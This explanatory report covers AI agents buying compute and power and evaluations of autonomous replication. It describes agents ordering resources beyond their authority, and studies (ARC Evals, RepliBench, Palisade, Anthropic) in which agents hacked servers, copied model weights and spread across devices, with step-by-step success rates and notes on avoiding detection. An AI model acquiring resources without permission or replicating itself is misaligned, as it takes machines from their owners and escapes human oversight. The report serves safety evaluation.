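# Evaluating AI agents that acquire compute and electricity for themselves

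## What does it mean for an AI agent to acquire its own compute and electricity?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps, such as running commands or making payments. Some agents can now rent servers and pay for them without a person approving each order, and automated systems already bid in power markets. An agent acquires compute (processing capacity) or electricity when it chooses which server to rent and for how long, or when to draw power and at what price. The person or organisation it acts for, called the principal, normally holds the account and pays the bill, so "its own" does not imply ownership.

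Researchers do not agree on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, finds that most definitions stress autonomy, pursuit of goals and long, complex tasks, but does not choose among them. The glossary definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, requires planning and adaptive action "with little to no human oversight", and gives delegating tasks to other agents as one example. Oversight comes in degrees, though. Software that fills in an order form for a manager to sign has acquired very little itself, but the same software would be making purchases if it had a payment card and a standing instruction.

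### Units, and three ways to get them

Most users of AI computing rent it from a cloud provider, which keeps computers in data centres and lets customers use them over the internet. A cloud instance is one of these computers, or part of one. The provider switches it on at a customer's request and usually charges for the time it runs. The expensive part for AI work is the GPU (graphics processing unit), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. A GPU-hour is one GPU rented for one hour, so eight GPUs rented for three hours make 24 GPU-hours.

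Electricity use is also measured in two ways. Kilowatts measure how fast a device is drawing energy, and kilowatt-hours measure how much it has drawn in total. For example, a heater that draws 2 kilowatts uses 1 kilowatt-hour in half an hour. Kilowatts relate to kilowatt-hours as the number of GPUs running relates to GPU-hours.

The most obvious way for an agent to acquire compute is to buy cloud capacity. For example, if a biology lab asks an agent to sort a batch of microscope images, the agent might rent a GPU server for the afternoon, run the job and shut the server down.

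An agent can also buy electricity or bid for it. For example, in a household with a battery and a tariff that changes every hour, software can decide when to charge the battery. Most American customers have less to decide. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), retail charges are based mainly on rates that state regulators approve, though a number of states let competing suppliers sell at market prices.

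The remaining form, rescheduling, involves no purchase. An agent might move a nightly job on machines its company already has from six in the evening to two in the morning, when the machines are idle and power costs less. This counts as acquisition because the job gets capacity or cheaper energy that it would not have had at its original hour, and on a shared cluster another team may have been counting on that capacity.

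### What a day of computing costs

NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* lists a peak demand of about 10.2 kilowatts for the DGX H100, a server with eight of the company's widely used H100 GPUs. Running at that power for 24 hours, the server uses 244.8 kilowatt-hours and supplies 192 GPU-hours.

The electricity is easy to price. In August 2026, US utilities earned an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour sold to industrial customers and 14.47 cents per kilowatt-hour sold to commercial ones, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

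Rental prices are less consistent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of transactions at neoclouds (younger cloud companies that specialise in GPUs) and a preliminary median of $3.53 across 36 advertised listings. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a latest H100 reading of $2.82, which blends prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces with the research firm's own contract surveys. The transaction figure is a better guide to what customers spend than the advertised price, which a buyer may never pay.

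| One eight-GPU server for one day | Quantity | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, industrial average (EIA) | 244.8 kWh | 9.64 cents | $23.60 |
| Electricity, commercial average (EIA) | 244.8 kWh | 14.47 cents | $35.42 |
| Rental, transaction index (EconoTimes) | 192 GPU-hours | $2.74 | $526.08 |
| Rental, advertised median (EconoTimes) | 192 GPU-hours | $3.53 | $677.76 |

At the industrial price, electricity comes to about 4.5 percent of the rental bill. This estimate could be too high, because servers seldom draw their maximum power, or too low, because the building also needs power for cooling. Adding 50 percent for cooling and other overheads would still leave electricity below 7 percent.

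An agent that rents compute therefore buys its electricity indirectly, as roughly 12 cents of each $2.74 GPU-hour, and never deals with a power company. It can save its principal more money by comparing providers than by reducing its electricity costs, because the 79-cent gap between the advertised median and the transaction price is more than six times the whole electricity cost.

Electricity prices matter more to a data center's operator than to someone renting one server. Ten thousand of these servers would draw 102 megawatts, about as much as a small city. At the industrial average price, their electricity would cost about $236,000 a day, or $86 million a year, and a price cut of one cent per kilowatt-hour would save almost $9 million a year. The same cut would save the tenant of one server $2.45 a day, if the provider passed it on. Buying electricity directly is therefore mainly relevant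 to agents that work for large sites.

These prices change over time. SemiAnalysis's H100 index was $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. A principal who set a $10,000 spending limit at the earlier price allowed about 1,500 GPU-hours, but by March 2026 the same limit allowed about 3,600. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while the prices of AI tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge) plunged. An agent with enough money may still be unable to rent the machine it wants. SemiAnalysis marked one category of H100 rental as sold out from February to April 2026.

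### Authorised and unauthorised acquisition

Acquisition is authorised when the agent obtains a resource within the limits its principal has set. Those limits cover how much the agent may acquire, what kind, for which task and until when, but ordinary payment and login systems check only some of them.

An acquisition can pass a price check and still exceed what the principal authorised. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives examples of this. In one, a task may spend twenty dollars on a single isolated, read-only server. The payment, order and delivery receipt all pass inspection, but the server comes with an administrator's credential that gives access far beyond the task. In another, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers when the principal permitted only one, and a budget monitor would have no charge to flag.

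Permission can also expire or shrink while the agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an invented company whose procurement agent negotiates for server hardware with a limit of $20,000. Partway through, the company realises it meant to set the limit at $10,000 and lowers it. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The purchase is unauthorised, even though the agent deceived no one and had permission when it began. Because the seller is another firm, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

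Several agents sharing one grant can produce the same result even when the principal has not changed their mind. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each purchase looks proper on its own, because a valid credential cannot show that another agent has already used up the grant.

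An acquisition is unauthorised if it falls outside what the principal decided to allow, whatever the agent's motives and even if a provider accepts the order. The term therefore covers cases as different as using a stolen payment card and relying on an outdated number in a settings file.

### Capability, propensity and permission

An agent's capability, propensity and permission are separate, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others. Capability is what the agent achieves when someone tells it to try. Propensity is what it tends to do without being told. Permission is what the principal allows it to do, which can change quickly even if the agent stays the same.

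An early experiment shows how far a test can isolate an agent's ability from its inclination. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents on twelve tasks relevant to autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources and keeps copies of itself running on new machines without human help. In one task, the agent had an Amazon cloud account and had to install an open-source language model on a rented server. The underlying models sometimes refused parts of the work, and a human overseer then edited the refusal so that the run could continue, because the researchers wanted to test the agents' ability to complete the tasks "rather than their inclination to do so".

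Because the evaluators had given the agent permission, the server task did not test whether it would rent servers unprompted. Success would have been evidence only of capability, and of a limited capability, since the agent did not have to open the account. A model that refuses such a task may still be able to do it, and may comply if someone retrains it or rewords the request.

Permission and capability are distinct in ordinary management too. Zhu and Wang point to governance work that rates an agent's technical capability separately from the autonomy its operator allows it. A company can tightly restrict a very capable agent, or carelessly give a mediocre one access to everything.

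### Ten servers on a valid account

Suppose a company gives an agent a working cloud account and asks it to run a job that needs one eight-GPU server for a day. The agent rents ten of these servers for the day. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the bill is about $5,261, when one server would have cost $526.

The episode provides almost no evidence about the agent's capability. The company had already opened the account and added a payment method, and ordering ten servers instead of one only requires changing a number in the command.

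It does look like excess acquisition, which is the difference between the resources an agent takes and the least it needed for its task. Here the excess is nine server-days, or $4,735. Excess should be measured in server-time or dollars rather than in the number of servers held at once, because ten servers for 2.4 hours supply the same 192 GPU-hours as one server for 24 hours, at the same price. If the job splits cleanly into ten parts, an agent that rents ten servers and releases them after 2.4 hours wastes nothing and finishes sooner. A quota, which limits how much an account may hold at once, would have blocked that sensible plan. A spending cap of $600 would have allowed it and still stopped the wasteful one.

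Whether the agent had permission depends on what the company told it. If the instruction was "one server", the other nine are unauthorised, even if the order went through. If it was "spend up to $6,000 and choose the size yourself", the agent stayed within its authority and the problem is wasted money. Most likely, somebody typed "run this job" and the account happened to allow ten servers.

In that middle case, the limits on the company's account are weak evidence that it consented to everything the agent did within them. Those limits fix what the provider will accept from the company as a whole, often for many projects at once, and say little about what anybody wanted for this job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists least privilege first among its ten principles for managing agents. Under that principle, an agent should have only the authority its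 task requires, and nine idle servers fall outside that. Still, firms also give human engineers some slack, and an engineer who orders too much is reprimanded but not fired. Without a stated limit, the dispute is about an instruction that nobody gave, and the company can easily avoid it by stating a limit beforehand.

Propensity is the hardest to infer from a single run. The agent may have ordered surplus servers because it misjudged the size of the job. It may have retried a request that timed out, with each attempt producing a server; *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that retries can reuse permission intended for a single purchase. Or it may have a general tendency to gather resources, which some theorists expect of agents with almost any goal. Repeated runs could distinguish these explanations. Duplicate orders in the log would point to the retry fault. A misjudgement should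 disappear once the agent knows the true requirement. If the agent still orders surplus servers after that, without duplicate requests, a general tendency to gather resources becomes a more plausible explanation.

Resource acquisition is useful to measure because it leaves records that do not depend on the agent's own description of what it did, such as the provider's bill, the site's electricity meter readings and a timestamped log of every request. An evaluator can compare these records with what the job required in dollars, GPU-hours or kilowatt-hours. Free services and rescheduled jobs may add nothing to the bill, so in those cases the evaluator has to rely mostly on the logs.

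## How can an agent rent and pay for cloud capacity today?

Even when nobody approves an agent's individual orders, a person has to set up its ability to buy. On the main commercial routes, someone first opens an account, signs in through a browser or puts money into a wallet, and the agent can then make many purchases after that one step.

### One purchase through Stripe Projects

The route that automates the most steps opened on 30 April 2026. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and other software, announced that day that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions and register domain names. Agents do this through Stripe Projects, a service from the payments company Stripe for ordering hosting and software services with typed commands. For example, a small firm without a Cloudflare account could ask its agent to open one and put a booking website online.

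A person first signs in to Stripe in a browser. Stripe instructs agents to run no further commands until the user confirms that sign-in is complete.

The agent then looks for an offer in Stripe's catalogue, which lists the plans and prices of more than 60 providers, up from 49 at an earlier expansion (Banna, *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*). The agent chooses according to what the firm asked for, so the firm need not know what any provider sells. Stripe also instructs agents to check the catalogue before telling a user to sign up anywhere by hand. This puts hosts outside the catalogue at a disadvantage, and Stripe can remove a provider at any time for any reason.

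The agent next needs a Cloudflare account. If the email address behind the Stripe login doesn't have one, Cloudflare creates it automatically and the agent continues. If the address already has an account, the user must approve the connection on a consent page. New customers presumably skip this step because a new account contains nothing that an agent could damage.

Cloudflare also requires a human to accept its terms of service. Depending on the settings, this may take little human involvement, because Stripe documents an option for scripts and agents that accepts providers' terms without showing a prompt. Under Stripe's (2026) developer terms, the user's decision to order a service counts as acceptance in any case.

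Nobody in this sequence establishes who or what the agent is. Stripe vouches for the signed-in user's identity, and Cloudflare relies on that. Stripe is also the main party that can refuse a user because of who they are. Its terms exclude people under government sanctions and give it the right to verify a user's identity.

Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token that stands in for the firm's card, and Cloudflare can charge it up to a limit. The agent never receives the card number, and if the firm has no card on file, the agent has to ask for one. The bank that issued the card can still decline the charge. Cloudflare says the default limit is $100 a month for each provider. Kernel, which provides web browsers for agents, warns that the default is often $50 and that charges above the limit fail, so a developer who wants its $200-a-month plan may have to raise the limit first.

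When Cloudflare accepts the order, it returns an API token, a secret string that identifies requests as coming from the account holder. Stripe's program stores the token, and the agent uses it to upload the booking site and start it. Cloudflare's acceptable-use policy still applies, and Stripe can suspend the firm's access to Stripe Projects without notice. Otherwise, the link between the two accounts lasts until the user removes it, so the agent can order more capacity after the website is finished.

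Stripe's terms make the firm, as the user, responsible for its agent's purchases "even if you did not authorize or review the transaction", including purchases that exceed the agent's authority or result from a hallucination. The exception is a technical error by Stripe itself. An acquisition can therefore bind the firm to the provider even if the firm did not authorise its agent to make it, in the sense of the previous section. The terms also treat each order as a direct contract between the firm and the provider, so the firm has to take any dispute to the provider.

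Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's place in the arrangement, and Banna reports that platforms can now set up services on behalf of their own developers. Someone could then sign in to a coding tool and have a hosting account opened for them without dealing directly with Stripe or the host.

Stripe's catalogue consists mostly of hosting, databases, communications and similar services, which suit a booking website better than a large computing job. At the transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour given earlier, the default $100 would rent an eight-GPU server for only about four and a half hours.

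### GPUs on an account that a person opened

For GPU work, the simplest route is still for a person to open an account and give the agent the credentials. Hyperbolic, which rents out GPUs, tells the person to create an account, verify an email address, deposit money, generate an API token and add the key that will later give access to the rented machine. The agent then places orders through an MCP server, a program that makes a set of tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard.

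Hyperbolic settles the questions of account and identity before the agent does anything, much as the evaluators did in the 2023 server task by Kinniment and colleagues. An insufficient balance can still prevent the agent from renting. Hyperbolic suggests an initial deposit of $25, which at $2.74 per GPU-hour would run an eight-GPU server for a little over an hour. After that, somebody has to decide whether to add more money.

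io.net, a company that rents out GPUs from a decentralised network of suppliers, has automated that decision as well. Its press release of 25 March 2026, which the payments trade publication The Green Sheet carried as The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), presents a service named Agent Compute as the first platform of its kind. The company claims more than 10,000 GPUs, prices up to 70 percent below those of traditional cloud providers, and provisioning "without human intervention".

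*Agent Cloud*, io.net's guide to what appears to be the same service under another name, describes a narrower arrangement, in which the agent connects with an API key from the user's io.net dashboard. The agent therefore needs a person, or at least an existing account, before it can start. With the key, it can browse the hardware, get a price estimate, start a machine, extend its running time and shut it down. io.net can still refuse an order if the chosen hardware has no free capacity or the request does not name a valid location.

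If an agent's account has too little credit for an order, io.net replies with a payment request. For example, if a job costs $526 and the account holds $400, the request is for slightly more than the missing $126 because it includes the payment provider's fee. The agent sends that amount in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, and repeats the order. If it sends too little, io.net holds the money and adds no credit until the full amount has arrived. According to the documentation, the benefit is that the agent can continue "without a human opening the dashboard".

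On Hyperbolic, a $25 deposit roughly limits how much compute an agent can use, because the work stops when the money runs out. On io.net, an agent that controls a wallet can refill the account and extend the machine's running time, so it is limited only by the wallet's balance. io.net says developers can set spending limits and resource caps, but they have to remember to do so.

### x402 and payment without an account

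io.net's payment request follows x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase created. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which is part of the web's basic protocol. Cloudflare documents the exchange:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a file or an answer from a model.
2. The server replies with what to pay, how much and where.
3. The agent pays and repeats the request, attaching a payment credential.
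4. The server checks the credential, either itself or through a service known as a facilitator, and returns the goods with a receipt.

The x402 standard does not require an account or an API key. If a seller asks for nothing beyond what the standard requires, the agent skips two of the usual stages of a purchase and only has to make a valid payment. A seller can also keep its accounts and use x402 only to collect money, as io.net does.

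When an agent pays depends on how the seller charges. At io.net, the agent transfers a fixed sum before the machine starts. This works badly when the cost isn't known in advance, as with a model priced by the length of its answer. For such cases, x402 has a scheme called "upto". Cloudflare explains that the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller sets the actual charge at settlement, based on usage. For example, an agent might authorise 50 cents for an answer and pay 31 cents.

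The agent still needs a wallet and a way to limit its spending. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells both as AgentCore payments. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a preview on 7 May 2026, and its *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced the full release on 18 August.

The human's role is clearer on this route than on the others. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes how a developer connects a wallet service from Coinbase or Stripe. The end user puts money into the wallet, by credit card or in USDC, and must give the agent permission to spend it. The developer can set a maximum spend and an expiry time for each session. When a seller requests payment, AWS's software checks the request against the session's budget before the wallet signs anything, and rejects any payment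 that would exceed the budget. The agent does not see the wallet's credentials and has no part in that check. AWS says it built the system this way because an agent can "misinterpret a response as authorization to spend", and because an unexpected retry can make it pay twice.

AgentCore payments gives agents only limited access to compute. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* focuses on purchases, often below a dollar, of market data, paywalled web pages, calls to AI models and temporary storage. During the preview, an agent could search more than 10,000 such services. An agent that pays per call for model answers has acquired compute, since it is using somebody else's GPUs. But it has not obtained a machine on which it can run a program of its choice, and that kind of compute matters more for questions about replication.

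### AP2 and signed mandates

A valid x402 payment is evidence that somebody paid, but it doesn't record what the user wanted. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds this record as a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has approved.

In Google's original design, the contents of a mandate depend on whether the user is present. Suppose a lab manager is watching while an agent orders a server. The seller signs a cart listing the exact item and price, and the manager approves it with a signature from a trusted device. If the manager will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which describes the purchase and sets conditions such as which sellers are acceptable and when the permission expires. The card network and the issuing bank learn from a further mandate, for the payment, that an agent took part.

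The seller and the payment processors check the signatures, and the bank can still decline the payment. Once the checks succeed, the money moves separately from the mandate, through a card network or whichever other payment system the parties use.

A signed mandate for "one eight-GPU server for one day, at most $600" would have settled the argument over the ten servers in the previous section, because the seller or the bank could have compared the order with it. The signature proves who gave the instruction and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't clarify a vague instruction such as "run this job".

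### The OpenClaw purchase

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets an AI model operate a computer and online services for its user. In February 2026 a bitcoin wallet company reported that an OpenClaw agent had used bitcoin to rent a server and buy model credits.

Taken at face value, those two purchases show that an agent with a funded wallet could buy from a server company and a model provider that accept bitcoin, and so get both the machine and the model it needs to run. Neither purchase is evidence that the agent obtained the money. An agent that spends from a wallet its owner has filled is in the same financial position as one with a prepaid Hyperbolic account, though it has more sellers to choose from. The publisher also sells the means of payment, so it had a commercial reason to stress the agent's independence.

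### Counting the tools that can spend money

No public register records how many agents buy compute. The nearest substitutes are counts of the tools that developers publish for agents. The UK AI Security Institute collected 27,899 listings of MCP servers for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and sorted more than 1,000 finance-related ones by how much they let an agent do. Among servers published between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share could carry out transactions, with the sharpest rise from June to July.

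In a newer study, *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 47 public servers with payment functions in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The two studies use different scales, so their levels do not match.

| Level | UK AI Security Institute: finance-related servers | Stein: payment functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | No payment functions |
| 1 | Reads a trusted source, such as stock data | Shows payment information only |
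| 2 | Reads and analyses without restriction | Creates a payment request or link |
| 3 | Enables execution, for example by managing logins | Pays through a third party, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Executes within boundaries, such as crypto transfers | Pays directly, as on a blockchain |
| 5 | Executes without restriction, as in general computer use | Not used |

The number of servers with payment functions in Stein's data grew about 34-fold, while the number of agent tools of every kind grew 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,900 to 177,000. The comparison is rough because servers and tools are different units, but it suggests that payment functions have spread about as fast as the market as a whole. About 8 percent of the 19,388 servers in Stein's data have them.

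Both studies used a language model to do the sorting. The Institute's researchers reviewed the model's results but did not check whether publishers' descriptions of their servers were true. In Stein's study, human validators agreed with the model's payment labels 83 percent of the time. The counts also cover all published servers, including any that have no users. Stein has download figures for some servers, but these count installations, not payments.

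Banna reports that agents make 70 percent of the requests for API resources that come through Stripe's command-line program. This figure is closer to actual use, but it covers all kinds of work with Stripe, not just purchases.

The scales differ most over general computer use, where an agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The Institute gives it as an example of the highest level of autonomy. Stein's instructions to the classifying model give a general computer-control server as an example of level 0, because payment is not its purpose. Yet an agent with a browser and a saved card could order a server from an ordinary cloud company's website without adding to Stein's total of 1,578.

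## How do evaluators test whether an agent could obtain compute and keep itself running?

In the purchases described so far, a person had opened an account, signed in or filled a wallet before the agent bought anything. Evaluators who study autonomous replication want to know how far an agent would get without that help. It would need money for a machine or some other way to get access to one, and it would have to install a working copy of itself there. The copy would then have to keep running after the first bill arrived or somebody noticed it. Evaluators mostly test these steps one at a time. In 2026 two teams tested several in sequence, but on machines that the agent took over rather than rented.

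### The ARC Evals pilot

The 2023 server task described earlier belonged to a pilot by ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which is now the separate organisation METR. Kinniment and colleagues used the pilot to define "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- earn money, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online;
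- turn that money, or anything else it has, into more compute;
- set up its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a plan isn't working and try a different one.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Scaffolding is the surrounding software that turns the model's text into actions.

The researchers deliberately chose a threshold that doesn't require a model to steal its own weights, so that it would still help bound the risk if somebody had already leaked or stolen the model. In that case the model would have nothing to break out of, and the people holding the copy could retrain it to be more dangerous. If the threshold required theft, a developer with good security could declare its model incapable of replication, but that finding would be worthless after a leak. Theft is also unnecessary for open-weight models, because anyone can download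 their weights.

One of the easiest of the twelve tasks was to find a password on the agent's own machine. In one of the hardest, the agent had an Amazon cloud account and had to retrain a language model to handle longer texts. Three of the four agents used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each task, and a person graded each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete.

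Human overseers checked actions that would affect the outside world, and occasionally blocked an action and made up its result. One task involved sending a deceptive email to a real student, who had consented to take part. The overseers planned to intercept the agent's messages and write the student's replies themselves. Other parts of the pilot were real, including the Amazon accounts and a debit card provided for the email task.

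The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they could not recover when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name.

Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks that they believed were easier than replicating in the wild. An agent able to replicate should pass most of them, so failing them was good evidence that these four agents could not replicate, but passing them would not have shown that they could. The researchers limited this conclusion to the agents they had built. They warned that retraining the same models could produce much stronger agents, and that the pilot gave little assurance about the next generation.

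### From under 5 percent to over 60 percent

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench is a set of 20 evaluations that separately test the skills an agent needs to replicate. These skills are stealing a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute and persisting there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider.

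On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The five top-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy a model onto the compute and keep their access to it.

One likely reason for this pattern is that sellers want their customers to succeed. A cloud company writes clear instructions, fixes confusing order forms and offers help when a payment fails. Nobody offers similar help to a program trying to stay on a machine against the machine owner's wishes.

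*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) reports a similar result from a benchmark that grades making a working copy and persistence on separate scales. The models tested faced significant obstacles to persistent replication, including difficulty retaining context.

The Institute judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, because its test tasks are simplified and an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected.

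### The arithmetic of chained steps

An average of 60 percent across separate evaluations does not amount to a 60 percent chance of replicating. An agent has to complete the steps in order, and failing at one prevents it from reaching the next. The chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the exact overall success rate when each rate counts only the runs that completed the step before. Evaluators who test each step separately, from a fresh start, have to assume that success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next.

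Suppose an agent succeeds at four steps with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If it gets one try at each, it completes the sequence about 11 percent of the time. If it gets k independent tries at a step, its chance of passing that step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With three tries at each step, its chance of completing the sequence is 57 percent.

| Invented example | One try | Three independent tries |
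|---|---|---|
| Obtain money | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Rent a server | 0.8 | 0.992 |
| Install a working copy | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Keep it running for a month | 0.3 | 0.657 |
| All four steps | 0.108 | 0.570 |

The agent's overall chance of success depends most on its weakest step. Making it perfect at obtaining money would raise its chance of completing every step in one try only from 10.8 to 12 percent, but doubling its success rate at the last step would double that chance. The 57 percent figure also assumes that the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If it had to start over each time, its chance of succeeding within three attempts would be only 29 percent.

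Retries are independent when failures are random, as with a dropped connection, but not when the agent lacks a skill, because it will fail again for the same reason. Suppose the 0.3 at the last step means the agent always succeeds on 30 percent of machines and never on the other 70 percent. Retrying on the same machine then doesn't help, and the overall chance of success falls from 57 to 26 percent. If all four steps work this way, the chance falls back to 11 percent.

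Some failures also prevent further tries. A bank that rejects an identity document may refuse a second application, and a clumsy attempt to stay on a machine may alert its owner. If each failure at the last step had an even chance of preventing further tries, an agent allowed up to three tries would complete that step 44 percent of the time instead of 66, and its overall chance of success would be 38 percent.

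*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier RepliBench result for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 task families when one success in ten tries counted as a pass. If the tries are independent, a model can reach 50 percent on that measure with a success rate of only 6.7 percent per try. The measure suits a step that an agent can easily repeat, such as restarting a program, but it would be misleading for an identity check that a bank allows only once.

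### Palisade's replication study

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research avoided combining separate scores by testing the steps in one sequence. In their main experiment, published in May 2026, the agent ran in one isolated environment, and a second environment contained a website with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the second environment and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software the model needs to act as an agent. No person helped during the run, which succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

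Agents using Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Agents using Claude and GPT models could not do this, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release those models' weights, so these agents copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Released | Successes, excluding refusals | Rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 0 of 36 |
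| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | 9 of 47 | 19% | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 16 of 48 | 33% | 11 of 59 |

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable for a capability evaluation, but it changes the rates substantially for some models. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate over all 82 runs was 15 percent. The samples are also small. With 36 runs, a measured rate of 33 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 20 and 50 percent.

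In a test with chained steps, Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs. It found the model files in 35 runs, copied them across in 8, started the model in 4, and got an answer from it in 2.

Opus 4.5 had largely solved copying, with a success rate of 86 percent at that step. Its weak point was the last step, where only 23 percent of the remaining runs got an answer. Opus 4.6 did not fall below 85 percent at any step. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step, so it stayed low while the model family improved at one step after another, then jumped from 16 to 81 percent in three months. An evaluator who tracked only the overall rate would have had little warning of that jump.

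The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first target, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, again excluding refusals. The researchers started each later stage from a saved success, so they could test it even when earlier runs had failed. At those rates, an agent with one try at each stage would make three copies in a row about once in 900 attempts.

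Nevertheless, Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The run started from one prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This shows that a complete chain is possible, but not how often the model would succeed. The model succeeded against the first target a third of the time. If every target had been that hard, its chance of three successes in a row would have been about 4 percent.

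Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate would not apply to later copies, because once it installs Qwen on a new machine, the next attempt depends on Qwen's ability.

Air and colleagues made several parts of the task easier than in reality. Each website had one simple flaw, lacked the usual defences such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where real sites rarely keep them. The researchers gave the agent the target's address, and every target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. They did not test whether the agent could find vulnerable servers with GPUs, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

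Moving the model could also attract attention, because Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that cybersecurity experts think moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably generate suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that an agent needs only 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. The experts' objection is stronger for companies that don't work with AI, but few of those have the GPUs the agent needs.

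### Anthropic's study of cheap devices

Needing a server with GPUs greatly limits where a model can spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether smaller models could avoid that limit by using household electronics. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models.

One experiment tested only whether the hardware was good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) across 15 Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, and none had enough memory to hold the model alone.

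The model worked, but slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, it would take 21 minutes to write 500 tokens, about a page, and a full day to write 34,000. An agent may need many thousands of tokens to finish one complicated task. The boxes cost $825 in total, enough to rent one H100 GPU for about 300 hours at the transaction price given earlier. The H100 would be far faster, so such devices make sense for an agent only if it doesn't pay for them.

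In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether a self-copying program driven by an AI model could spread across eight connected cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. They put the program on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

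Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. In a separate evaluation, one with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Their argument relies heavily on this forecast because the model that spread successfully was larger than the one that ran on the TV boxes.

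The study also contains evidence that retries can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In one test, small models left notes for the copies that came after them. Nolan reports that the first generation completed the setup task 45 percent of the time, and that later generations, which could read the notes, succeeded up to 84 percent of the time. Assuming a 45 percent chance for every attempt would have underestimated the later copies' success rate.

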